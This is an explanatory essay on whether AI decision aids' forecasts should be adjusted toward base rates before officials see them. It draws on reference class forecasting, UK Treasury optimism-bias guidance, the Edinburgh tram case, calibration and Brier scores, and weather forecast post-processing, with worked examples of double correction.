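# Should AI decision aids be corrected toward base rates before users see them?

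## Base rates, calibration and what a correction changes

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an estimate or a probability and leaves the decision to them. Whoever supplies or runs the aid can adjust its figures before the user sees them, commonly by moving them toward the base rate. The base rate is how often the outcome has occurred in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. For two decades, governments have adjusted cost estimates for large projects using the record of past ones. AI models now serve as decision aids, which raises the question of whether their output should be adjusted in the same way.

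Suppose an AI aid gives a rail scheme a 70% chance of finishing on budget, but only 30% of similar schemes did so. The official deciding whether to fund it could be shown the 70%, the 30%, a figure in between, or both figures with an explanation. The right choice depends on why the numbers differ, which no one can tell from the numbers alone. The aid may have picked up something real about this scheme, such as easy ground or an experienced contractor. It may also have reproduced the optimism of the planning documents it was given.

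The 30% in this example is close to the real record. The UK's Department for Transport (2021) published *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects' study of past projects. Of 355 rail projects, about seven in ten cost more than estimated in the full business case, which is the basis for the decision to build, and about three in ten stayed within the estimate. Six in ten of the 18 UK projects went over, which would make the base rate 40%. Eighteen projects are too few to distinguish 40% from 30%, and Oxford Global Projects advised using the international figures for any class of project with fewer than 20 UK examples.

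A base rate is usable only once someone has defined both the reference class and the outcome. Here, the definition of "on budget" matters even more than the choice of country. The study's estimates included no reserve for risk. Half the rail projects cost at most 19% more than estimated, and 80% cost at most 60% more. If the official's budget already includes a 60% reserve, the base rate for staying within it is 80%, and the aid's 70% looks slightly pessimistic.

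### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Forecasters often know how similar cases turned out but ignore it. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published in 1979, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) attributed this to people relying mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of other novels.

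In planning, this habit produces the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's name for the tendency to underestimate a project's time or cost even after long experience of projects that ran over. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that it also occurs when forecasters are penalized for estimating too low. They attributed it partly to the way small risks combine. A building project finishes on time only if materials arrive, workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but with ten independent hazards at 10% each, the chance that at least one will occur is 65%. People are bad at judging such combinations intuitively. Planners who add a margin for overruns seldom add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate.

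Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. They called this an external approach, and working through the plan an internal one. These are now called the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo linked the inside view to a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique.

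In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he came upon the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and asked each member to estimate when they would finish a draft textbook. The answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years. The expert's own estimate had been in line with everyone else's, and he had not connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own until Kahneman asked.

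Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside-view forecast a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. The story is better evidence of how easily an expert can know a base rate without using it. He treats the base rate as a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the category. Case details should then move the prediction by an amount that depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before.

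An AI aid that reads a business case starts from a plan, as the curriculum team did, but its training data may also include the histories of many late and costly railways. The planning fallacy is a finding about people, so finding out which way a given model errs requires checking its own past forecasts.

### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives two explanations for why estimates of costs and benefits turn out too favourable. Optimism bias is a disposition to judge future events more favourably than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understating of costs and overstating of benefits to get a project approved. Only optimism bias is an error of judgement, since a promoter who misrepresents the figures may have a good private forecast.

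Honest error and lying produce much the same pattern in the data, which is why researchers have argued over them. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the underestimates and that lying explained them best. They relied on the persistence of overruns, arguing that honest forecasters should learn from decades of them. Kahneman and Lovallo replied in a 2003 exchange in *Harvard Business Review* that there were several reasons to doubt that people learn this way. Persistence is therefore weak evidence for either side. Testimony is more direct evidence of motive. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, reports one engineer's reason for low estimates: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

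After further discussion, Kahneman and Flyvbjerg agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both cause overruns. Flyvbjerg argues that optimism dominates when stakes and political pressure are low, and that misrepresentation matters more as they rise, though optimism remains. Other scholars doubt that bias of either kind is the main cause. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review such research in *Reference class forecasting* (2025) and consider the science far from settled. This research attributes overruns to complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error, and finds pessimistic estimators as well as optimistic ones.

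The remedy depends on the cause. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recommend the outside view against delusion, and transparency, accountability and better incentives against deception. A percentage taken from past overruns reflects both causes, since both contributed to those overruns. It should keep correcting the estimates of honest optimists as long as they stay equally optimistic. But a promoter who knows the percentage in advance can lower the estimate to cancel it out. The people who wrote the cost plan given to an AI aid may have a project to sell, even though the aid does not.

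### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Whether 70% is the wrong figure for the rail scheme depends on how the aid's earlier forecasts turned out. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and a forecaster can have either property without the other.

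The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If 90 of 300 rail schemes finish on budget, a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.7², or 0.49, on each of the 90 successes and 0.3², or 0.09, on each of the 210 failures, for an average of 0.21. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help an official choose among the 300 schemes.

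Another forecaster says 10% for 200 of the schemes, of which 20 succeed, and 70% for the other 100, of which 70 succeed. Calibration is again perfect, but the Brier score falls to 0.13. If the aid in the opening example has a record like this, its 70% is sound, even though the base rate for all rail schemes is 30%. Moving it to 30% would discard the aid's information about the scheme. A gap between a forecast and a base rate is a reason to check the record, but does not by itself show an error.

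Many real forecasters rank cases fairly well but give the wrong probabilities. Suppose an optimistic aid assigns a probability of 40% to each of the 200 weak schemes and 90% to each of the 100 strong ones. Its score is about 0.20. The table compares three ways of correcting it.

| Forecast | 200 weak schemes (10% succeed) | 100 strong schemes (70% succeed) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, optimistic | 40% | 90% | 0.203 |
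| Replaced by the base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Moved halfway to the base rate | 35% | 60% | 0.175 |
| Matched to observed frequencies | 10% | 70% | 0.130 |

Replacing every figure with the base rate makes the aid perfectly calibrated but slightly raises its Brier score. It also gives the official less information, because the weak and strong schemes now look alike. Moving each figure part of the way, which statisticians call shrinkage, does better here and keeps the ranking. Matching each figure to its observed frequency does best, but it requires a record of the aid's own forecasts and their outcomes, not just a record of past railways.

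Current AI models can show the same split. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses from experimental evidence. Half the hypotheses were true by design, so always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than that. Yet each model would rank a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one about three times in four. The models also underestimated how often the hypotheses were true. Some of this may come from the test itself, because the researchers balanced data that were originally unbalanced, and a model that relied on expectations from published biology would have started from the wrong base rate. Either way, a correction designed for human optimism would have made these forecasts less accurate.

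### Where a correction can enter

A correction can be made at any stage from the model's training up to the user's decision. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3, with scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities, which improved both calibration and discrimination; their best version scored 0.177. A developer or user can instead put the base rate in the prompt. When the researchers told models to start from a prior of 50%, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse.

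A post-hoc correction changes a model's probabilities after the model has produced them. Igoe and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which passes every probability through one fitted curve. This brought calibration close to that of the trained models, but it could not change discrimination because the curve keeps the cases in the same order. Fitting the curve also required cases with known outcomes.

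Some post-hoc corrections extremise probabilities, meaning that they push them away from 50% rather than toward a base rate, on the theory that language models hedge too much. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, such a correction lowered the Brier score, where lower is better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed version raised it slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That version would raise the rail scheme's 70% to 81%, while a correction toward the base rate would lower it toward 30%. To interpret a corrected figure, users therefore need to know which way it moved and on what evidence.

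The screen's designer can leave the forecast alone and print the base rate beside it, or show the corrected figure with or without the raw one. Users can also make the correction themselves. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, an analyst explained the calculation to the expert, who could keep the original estimate, adopt the computed one or settle in between. They added that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Some users neglect base rates, and others privately lower any forecast they think is too optimistic. Suppose the base rate is 30% and a supplier has already moved a 70% forecast halfway to it, to 50%. If the user then moves it halfway again, the decision will be based on 40%. This double correction can happen without either party knowing what the other did.

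### Four views

Four main views compete on what the official should see.

- Correct first: adjust the forecast by the record of similar cases before anyone relies on it, as the UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* requires for estimates of project costs, benefits and duration.
- Show both: put the raw forecast and the corrected forecast side by side, with the reason for the difference.
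- Repair the forecaster: find out why the model's probabilities are off and change the model, its data or its instructions, leaving the output alone.
- Adjust for the user: measure how people respond to the figures and choose what to display by the decisions that result.

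## The case for correcting first: how governments adjust project estimates

People who want estimates corrected first argue that knowing about a bias does not remove it. Flyvbjerg takes this from Kahneman and Tversky, who held that people still experience an illusion of sight or judgement when they are aware of it. In their view, awareness can only help people recognise when to stop trusting their impressions and check them against evidence. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions, though they base this on their experience rather than on measurement.

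British experience supports the same conclusion. In 2003, the Treasury told departments to allow for optimism in their estimates. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) described over-optimism as a particularly persistent problem, even though public managers widely recognised it and Treasury guidance covered it. This counts against relying on awareness, but it also weakens the case for a rule, since departments had been under one for a decade.

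Reminding people of relevant facts reduces their overconfidence somewhat. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg cites, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers in the same subject. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Both groups already knew these facts, but the second group's expectations were 20% lower, though still overconfident. Supporters of correcting first conclude that someone else should make the adjustment, by a fixed rule, before the decision.

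Cities compete for national money to build railways, so a city that corrected its forecast alone would make its own project look worse. Flyvbjerg concludes that no single city has an incentive to remove the bias. A ministry can remove this disadvantage with a rule that adds the same percentage to every bid, but it cannot stop promoters from lowering their estimates beforehand.

Correcting estimates by a standard percentage makes sense only if most of the errors are in the same direction. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, report that 86% of the large transport projects in their data cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28%. Unbiased forecasters would overestimate about as often as they underestimated. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the bias stayed constant over the 86 years their data cover.

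Flyvbjerg and colleagues were replying to two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called a lump-sum uplift "a gross oversimplification of reality". They answered that every forecast simplifies, and compared detailed cost estimating to trying to beat a casino by studying how gambling works. The comparison makes their method look slightly better than it is, because a roulette wheel has the same odds on every spin, while the odds for a railway depend on which past railways the analyst counts.

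### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting, as British transport officials use it, adjusts a project's estimate using the errors in past estimates for similar projects. An analyst chooses the similar projects and builds a distribution of their overruns. The funder decides how much risk of overrun to accept, and the analyst uses the distribution to find the corresponding uplift, which is the amount added to the estimate.

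The reference class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for its members to resemble the project in hand. The UK's 2004 transport guidance put all roads in one class, from motorways to bus lanes and cycle facilities. Rail ran from metros to high-speed lines, and bridges and tunnels were grouped as "fixed links". Analysts can test such groupings. For the 2020 revision, Oxford Global Projects checked whether transport cost overruns differed between bridges and tunnels, between regions of the world or with the size of the budget, and found no significant differences. Three-year schemes overran by about 13% and ten-year schemes by about 30%, but the link with duration was no longer significant once the analysts allowed for the type of project, so they did not split the classes by duration. When a group is small, such tests are weak grounds for pooling because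 they can miss a large difference.

Sometimes the analyst has to leave data out. Oxford Global Projects had records of 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. The median project cost only £650,000, and most were maintenance or enhancement work. Adding them would have made the rail class about sixteen times as large and a much worse guide to the cost of a new line, so the analysts excluded them and suggested a base cost of £7 million as the dividing line.

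To build the distribution, the analyst divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost and subtracts one. An estimate of £200 million and a final cost of £250 million give an overrun of 25%. Both figures must be in the same year's prices, and the estimate must exclude any reserve for risk. The analyst must also choose which of a project's successive estimates to use. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know how well informed the decision makers were. Using the budget at the signing of contracts usually gives smaller overruns, and measures how well contractors kept to their budgets.

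The distribution also depends on which projects' records are available. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their sample is probably not representative. They argue that true overruns are likely to be higher than in their sample, because well-run projects keep better data and managers of bad ones have reason to withhold theirs.

Funders have to decide how much risk of overrun to accept, since the data cannot determine that. On the 2004 figures, a funder willing to accept a 50% risk of overrun on a road would add 15% to the base estimate. Accepting a 20% risk would mean adding 32%, and accepting a 10% risk would mean adding 45%. Flyvbjerg reports that the Department for Transport was typically willing to accept a 20% risk on large local schemes.

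Project managers can argue for a lower uplift, but Flyvbjerg would allow one only if they show that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did for the projects in the reference class. Believing that their project is special doesn't count as evidence, since the managers of the past projects probably believed the same of theirs. Managers with a worse record should get a higher uplift.

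The British uplift multiplies a project's own estimate by a factor based on the usual error in its reference class. Flyvbjerg describes the general method as pulling a forecaster's best guess toward the average of the class, but the uplift doesn't pull the estimate toward the average cost of a railway. After the uplift, a scheme estimated at £2 billion is still twice as expensive as one estimated at £1 billion, so the correction keeps whatever the estimators learned about the two sites. This is closer to matching probabilities to observed frequencies than to shrinking them toward a base rate, and the equivalent for an AI aid would be a correction based on that aid's own past errors.

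### From the Mott MacDonald study to the 2026 Green Book

The British rules grew out of a study of past procurement. In an answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2001), the Treasury minister Andrew Smith said the study would measure cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in major public projects over 20 years. It covered defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport. According to a second answer (Hansard, 2001), it left out public-private partnerships because the Treasury wanted it to inform risk assessment for future projects that the public sector would procure itself. This in effect narrowed the reference class to comparable projects.

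In 2003, the UK Treasury issued guidance on what it described as "a demonstrated, systematic tendency for project appraisers to be overly optimistic". The guidance accompanied a new edition of the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising spending proposals, and called for explicit adjustments based on data from past projects. The Treasury's evidence came from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

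Departments without better evidence could take percentage uplifts from a table in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which drew on Mott MacDonald's results. For capital costs, these ranged from 3% to 44% for standard civil engineering and from 10% to 200% for IT development. The upper figures were averages of past optimism bias at the outline business case, the second of three stages at which officials review a large project. The table gave no probability distribution, so officials could not use it to find the uplift for a chosen level of risk.

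The Department for Transport wanted such distributions for its own schemes and commissioned Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), which he produced with the consultancy Cowi. The reference classes contained 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 fixed links. From August 2004, local authorities seeking government money for transport projects had to use the uplifts to account for optimism bias. Consultants first applied them that October, to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg checked with Kahneman and Lovallo, who knew of no earlier practical use of reference class forecasting.

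The method had Danish roots. Cowi is a Danish firm, and Flyvbjerg was then at Aalborg University in Denmark. By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues listed Scandinavia, the United States, China and Switzerland among the places where governments or companies took the bias into account.

Under the current rule, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), officials must raise estimated costs and durations, and lower estimated benefits, at the start of an appraisal. They should base the percentages on their own organisation's average past forecast errors, and consider errors on similar projects, including those of similar public bodies. The generic table is for organisations without such evidence. As planning proceeds, officials identify the project's specific risks and may spend money to prevent some of them. They then reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risk prevented.

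HM Treasury defines contingency, the allowance for remaining risks, as whatever is left of the adjustment plus the value of any risk that officials have not prevented. Read literally, this can count the same risk twice. Suppose the original adjustment is £190 million, and officials identify £100 million of specific risks and prevent £60 million of them. The remaining adjustment is £130 million, which presumably still covers the £40 million of identified risks they did not prevent. Under the definition, officials would add that £40 million again, making the contingency £170 million.

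To prevent a similar double correction in the transport uplifts, Oxford Global Projects insists that officials apply an uplift only to the base estimate, which excludes any reserve.

### The 2020 transport data

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* replaced the 2004 classes with larger ones, using data gathered up to 2020. The table shows cost overruns relative to the estimate in the full business case, pooled across countries. The means exclude the lowest and highest 5% of projects.

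| Class | Projects | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |

For a rail scheme with a base estimate of £1 billion, adding the median overrun gives a budget of £1.19 billion. Adding the mean overrun gives £1.3 billion, and adding the 80th-percentile overrun gives £1.6 billion.

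The 2004 uplifts would have raised the same estimate to £1.4 billion at the median and £1.57 billion at the 80th percentile. With a reference class nearly eight times as large, the later median uplift for rail was half the earlier one, while the 80th-percentile uplift barely changed. For roads, the median uplift rose only from 15% to 16%, but the 80th-percentile uplift rose from 32% to 47%. Even if the underlying bias is as constant as Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe, estimates of its size can change a good deal with the data.

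A single percentage describes IT projects less well than any other class. The median IT project cost what its planners expected, and only four in ten went over, but the mean overrun is 42% because some projects went over by very large amounts. An uplift set at the median would add nothing to IT estimates, even though the main risk comes from those large overruns.

Forecasters also overestimated benefits. Across 132 rail projects, passenger numbers fell short of forecasts by 25% on average. Suppose the £1 billion scheme is expected to bring benefits worth £1.5 billion, or £1.50 for each pound of cost. If benefits fall in line with passenger numbers, cutting them by 25% and raising the cost by 30% leaves £1.125 billion of benefits for £1.3 billion of cost, or about 87p per pound. HM Treasury warns officials not to reject a proposal on this ratio alone, since some benefits have no monetary value,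 but a correction of this size could easily change a decision.

Estimates made earlier in planning need a larger allowance for overruns. At the strategic outline business case, the first of three stages, the 80th percentile overrun for rail is 121%. It falls to 77% at the outline business case and 60% at the full business case. The median stays at 19% throughout, which surprised Oxford Global Projects. The firm suggests that planners keep close to their early figures, so the typical project carries the same bias through each stage, while major changes of scope affect only some projects. If so, officials have good reason to correct the first estimate before everyone starts working from it.

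The figures for the earlier stages deserve some caution. For rail, roads, fixed links and buildings alike, the 80th percentile is exactly 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and 61 points higher at the strategic outline stage. Separate measurements for each class would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the analysts probably estimated one effect for each stage and added it to every class.

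Flyvbjerg, the method's leading advocate, began and later expanded the database that supplied the revised data, so outside scrutiny is valuable. *Peer review of optimism bias research report* judged the analysis rigorous and the findings well supported, but doubted that the recommendations suited smaller projects, because the data came mainly from large and complex ones.

### Removing a bias and adding a margin

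Raising the budget from £1 billion to £1.19 billion removes a bias. Based on the past schemes, the new budget is as likely to be too high as too low. Raising it further to £1.6 billion adds a safety margin of £410 million. A budget that is enough four times in five will usually be too high, and the funder accepts this in return for a smaller risk of running short.

The right figure depends on the decision. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend the median for someone who accepts an even chance of overrun, and the mean for someone who funds many projects and can offset overruns on some with savings on others. A funder with one or a few large projects usually wants the 80th percentile, and some clients have gone as high as the 95th. Oxford Global Projects advises using the means in the table when weighing costs against benefits.

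The difference becomes large across a programme. Based on the mean overrun, a ministry funding ten £1 billion rail schemes would expect to spend about £13 billion. If it budgeted each scheme at the 80th percentile, it would set aside £16 billion. Some reserve above £13 billion would be prudent because the means leave out the most extreme overruns, but the ministry could be tying up as much as £3 billion that it could use elsewhere.

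A generous budget can also raise costs. Flyvbjerg cites a construction-industry saying that reserves get spent because they are there, and recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplifts. HM Treasury advises officials typically not to allocate the contingency directly to the project, because the government insures itself. Officials instead use the contingency to work out what reserves the organisation may need.

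The supplier of an AI aid can confuse bias and margin in the same way. Suppose the aid estimates that the rail scheme will cost £1 billion, but the supplier worries about complaints over overruns and displays £1.6 billion as the "corrected" estimate. An official who takes this for the expected cost may reject a worthwhile scheme. Another official, who usually adds 60% to base estimates, would budget £2.56 billion.

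Correcting a bias and adding a safety margin are harder to tell apart when the estimate is a probability. Lowering a 70% chance of success to 50% removes a bias only if half of the cases the aid previously rated at 70% succeeded. If 70% of them succeeded, the forecast was already calibrated, and lowering it adds a safety margin that makes it misleading. Flyvbjerg and colleagues stress that in reference class forecasting the client chooses the level of risk. A supplier who builds a margin into the displayed figure makes that choice for the client, who may never learn of it.

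### Weather services and the argument for AI aids

For about half a century, weather services have corrected computer forecasts before publishing them. A weather model divides the atmosphere into grid cells too coarse to capture every valley or stretch of coast, so its forecasts for clear winter nights in a particular town may be too warm year after year. Statisticians compare the model's past forecasts with a local weather station's temperature readings, fit an equation to the relationship and apply it to each new forecast. The US National Weather Service calls its version model output statistics. The public normally sees only the corrected temperature. The method suits weather forecasting unusually well because services issue forecasts every day and learn the outcome within days. But a new version of the model may make different errors, so forecasters sometimes run it on past weather to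 build a new record for the correction.

The argument for correcting AI aids is similar. An official may know that a model tends to be overconfident but have no reliable way to adjust a particular figure using judgment alone. Whoever runs the aid can fit one correction to its past record, document it, and apply it to every new forecast. This takes little effort, and it happens before the official becomes attached to the raw number. But the argument depends on conditions that transport and weather forecasts meet better than many AI forecasts do.

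Correcting estimates in advance works only if the bias is stable and runs in a known direction. Transport planners have underestimated costs for generations, but suppliers often replace AI models within months, and a new model may err in the opposite direction. A user can also change the bias by rewording the prompt or supplying different documents. A correction fitted to last year's model could make this year's forecasts worse.

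Correction also requires many comparable cases. Twenty projects may be enough for a reference class, but checking a probability takes more. If 14 of 20 cases given a 70% chance succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. With 280 successes in 400 cases, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 75%. An aid in daily use can accumulate 400 cases far sooner than a ministry that builds railways. The cases still have to resemble the one at hand, and a record of mostly small software purchases would be a poor guide to a new rail line.

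Finally, someone has to record each forecast and its outcome. Infrastructure outcomes can take many years to arrive, and the newest rail project in the 2020 data dates from 2011. An AI aid that starts estimating the cost of new railways in 2026 will have few finished projects to learn from until well into the 2030s. Testing it on old projects would be quicker, but the model may have learned in training how those projects turned out. Its raw forecasts would then look more accurate than they are, and the correction would be too small.

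## The case for showing the raw forecast and the correction together

People who favour showing both figures accept that a forecast may need correcting, but they object to a correction the user can't see. Under their approach, the official deciding on the rail scheme would see the model's 70%, the 30% base rate, and the size and source of the correction.

Some corrections turn out to be wrong, and showing them lets other people check them. Doctors judge a lung test by comparing the result with the one expected for a similar person, and for years the standard equations adjusted that expectation for race. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that the adjustment did not improve the prediction of clinical events and may have hidden lung disease in Black patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral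 equations in April 2023. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* applied both sets of equations to about 9,000 patients. The two sets disagreed for 13% of Black patients about whether the result showed a restrictive pattern, one of the main types of abnormality. The researchers could make this comparison because they had the original measurements.

Officials also know things about their own cases that the supplier doesn't. Suppose the scheme is a £5 million station refurbishment, below the £7 million dividing line that Oxford Global Projects suggested for its rail figures. An official who can see that the base rate comes from much larger projects can give it less weight, but would have no way to know that the comparison is poor from a corrected 50% alone.

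When UK officials adjust an estimate to give more weight to benefits that go to poorer households, HM Treasury already requires them to present the weighted and unweighted estimates together, "so that decision makers can see the effect".

### The Treasury's worked example

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to record a correction for optimism bias and then reduce it. Option Spruce is an imaginary infrastructure project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The Treasury's generic table gives an upper uplift of 66% for non-standard civil engineering, the category that covers this project, so officials add £66 million, for a total of £166 million.

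As planning proceeds, they identify a risk that would add £30 million to the cost if it happened. They change the plan to prevent it, at a cost of £10 million. The base cost rises to £110 million, and the adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million. No other identified risks remain, so the contingency is also £36 million.

| Line | At the outset | After officials prevent the risk |
|---|---|---|
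| Base cost | £100 million | £110 million |
| Adjustment for optimism bias | £66 million | £36 million |
| Sum of the two | £166 million | £146 million |

Each step has its own line, so a reader can see that the total fell by £20 million because officials spent £10 million to remove a £30 million risk. To reduce the adjustment, they had to prevent the risk, not just identify it.

The separate lines also make the example easy to criticise. The Treasury deducts the full £30 million without giving the probability of the risk occurring. If that probability was one in three, prevention saved only £10 million on average, so the adjustment should have fallen to £56 million and the total would have stayed at £166 million. A reviewer who received only the final £146 million could not have found this problem.

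HM Treasury's older guidance, the source of the 66%, allows a less transparent reduction. Officials start from the upper figure and reduce it by a mitigation factor between 0 and 1, depending on how well they have managed the causes of past overruns. A factor of 0.45 would leave Spruce with almost the same £36 million, but the factor alone would not show which risk officials had prevented or its cost.

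Separate lines help only readers who see all of them. In the Spruce example, the £110 million goes in the economic case, the part of the proposal that weighs costs and benefits to society. The £36 million goes in the financial case, which covers the effect on public budgets. A reader of only the economic case would see a cost with no remaining allowance for optimism. The Institute of Risk Management's report *Managing Cost Risk & Uncertainty In Infrastructure Projects* recommends considering cost and risk estimates side by side, partly to avoid counting the same risk twice.

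### How Edinburgh's correction fell to zero

Edinburgh's tram project shows the risk of letting a project team decide how far to reduce the correction. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, the company running the project classed it as standard civil engineering in 2005, which meant an uplift of 44%. The available funding could cover that uplift, but not the 66% for non-standard work, which Flyvbjerg told the inquiry was the right category. The company's risk manager said the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

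By the final business case in 2007, the company had reduced the uplift to zero because it believed that its risk management had removed the optimism. It relied instead on a 12% allowance for specific risks. It planned to finish the design before agreeing a price and to move underground pipes and cables before the main works began. Neither happened on time, so the company had in effect removed the uplift for risks it had not prevented. Moving the pipes and cables alone cost about £50 million more than planned.

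The business case stated that it included no allowance for optimism bias. Transport Scotland, the Scottish government's transport agency, had asked for a higher uplift that January, but the project went ahead without one. Showing the correction therefore lets others object, but someone also needs the authority to act on the objection. The business case also implied that Transport Scotland had agreed to omit the allowance. The inquiry found no record of this agreement and concluded that the document was misleading on this point.

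Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that he had never seen a reduction in the uplift turn out to be justified, and he would allow one only for a team with a proven record. He also objected to reducing the uplift as a team's risk analysis becomes more detailed, because the same optimism can affect the analysis. The Treasury's current rule is stricter than the one he criticised, since officials must now prevent a risk, not just analyse it. But officials on the project may still judge whether they have prevented it.

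### What the screen and the log would contain

For the rail scheme, a screen based on the same principle could look like this.

| Item | Rail scheme |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Final cost is no higher than the estimate in the full business case, excluding any reserve for risk |
| Model's raw forecast | 70% |
| Base rate | 30%, from 355 past rail projects |
| Correction | Down 20 percentage points |
| Corrected forecast | 50% |
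| Source of the correction | Fixed rule: halfway to the base rate. Not yet tested on this aid's rail forecasts |

The last line matters most because the 50% looks the same whether the correction is based on a rule of thumb or on hundreds of the aid's own forecasts. The supplier has to use a rule of thumb until the aid has a record on completed schemes, and an official should trust that correction less.

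The log would record everything shown on the screen, along with the date, the model version, the prompt and the documents the model received. It would also record the probability the official finally used, the reason if this differed from the corrected figure and, years later, the outcome. Other official bodies already keep similar records. Statistical offices remove regular seasonal patterns from economic data, and the European Statistical System's *ESS Guidelines on Seasonal Adjustment* (2015) encourage them to document every step and publish the details. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Introduction to risk* advises officials to list each risk in a log and to use their risk analysis when adjusting for optimism bias.

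Without the raw forecasts, nobody could later check whether the correction had helped. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The fixed version of Platt scaling tested in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* made another system's score slightly worse, so a supplier can't assume that a correction that worked for one system will work for the next.

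The log also provides evidence for a smaller correction. Suppose it contains 400 comparable forecasts of about 70%, and 260 of those schemes (65%) finished on budget. A correction of 5 points would then fit the record better than one of 20.

Evidence about the scheme itself can also justify a smaller correction, as preventing the risk did for Spruce. Of every 100 past rail schemes, about 70 went over budget. Suppose unexpected ground conditions were the sole cause in 14 of those, and a full survey has now ruled them out for this scheme. The relevant base rate for finishing within budget then rises from 30% to 44%, and the halfway rule gives 57% instead of 50%. To make this adjustment, the official would need both the survey and data on why past schemes went over budget.

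This reasoning doesn't apply to a correction based on the aid's own errors. If the aid's input included the survey, its 70% forecast already reflects the favorable findings. Justifying a smaller correction would then require evidence that the aid overestimates surveyed schemes by less than it overestimates others.

### A case of double correction

Suppose a supplier lowers the rail forecast from 70% to 50% and shows only the 50%. Suppose also that 50% is right, so half of all such schemes finish on budget. A scheme that finishes on budget brings a net benefit of £110 million, and one that goes over brings a net loss of £90 million. The expected result is half of £110 million minus half of £90 million, a gain of £10 million, so the official should fund the scheme.

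But the official knows that only 30% of rail schemes finish on budget and has heard that AI models are too optimistic. The official assumes the 50% is a raw forecast and moves it halfway to the base rate, to 40%. The scheme now has an expected loss of £10 million (40% of £110 million minus 60% of £90 million), so the official turns it down. Across 20 such schemes, the public would lose £200 million in expected benefits.

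This mistake raises the Brier score only slightly. If half the schemes succeed, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the twice-corrected 40% scores 0.26, and the uncorrected 70% scores 0.29. By this measure, correcting twice is better than not correcting. But it leads to the wrong decision here, because the break-even probability of 45% lies between 40% and 50%.

With the full display, the official would see that the supplier had already allowed for optimism. Any further reduction would need a different reason, such as news that the contractor is in financial trouble. If the correction is hidden, an official who suspects that the supplier lowers its figures may also make the opposite mistake and raise them without knowing how much they were lowered.

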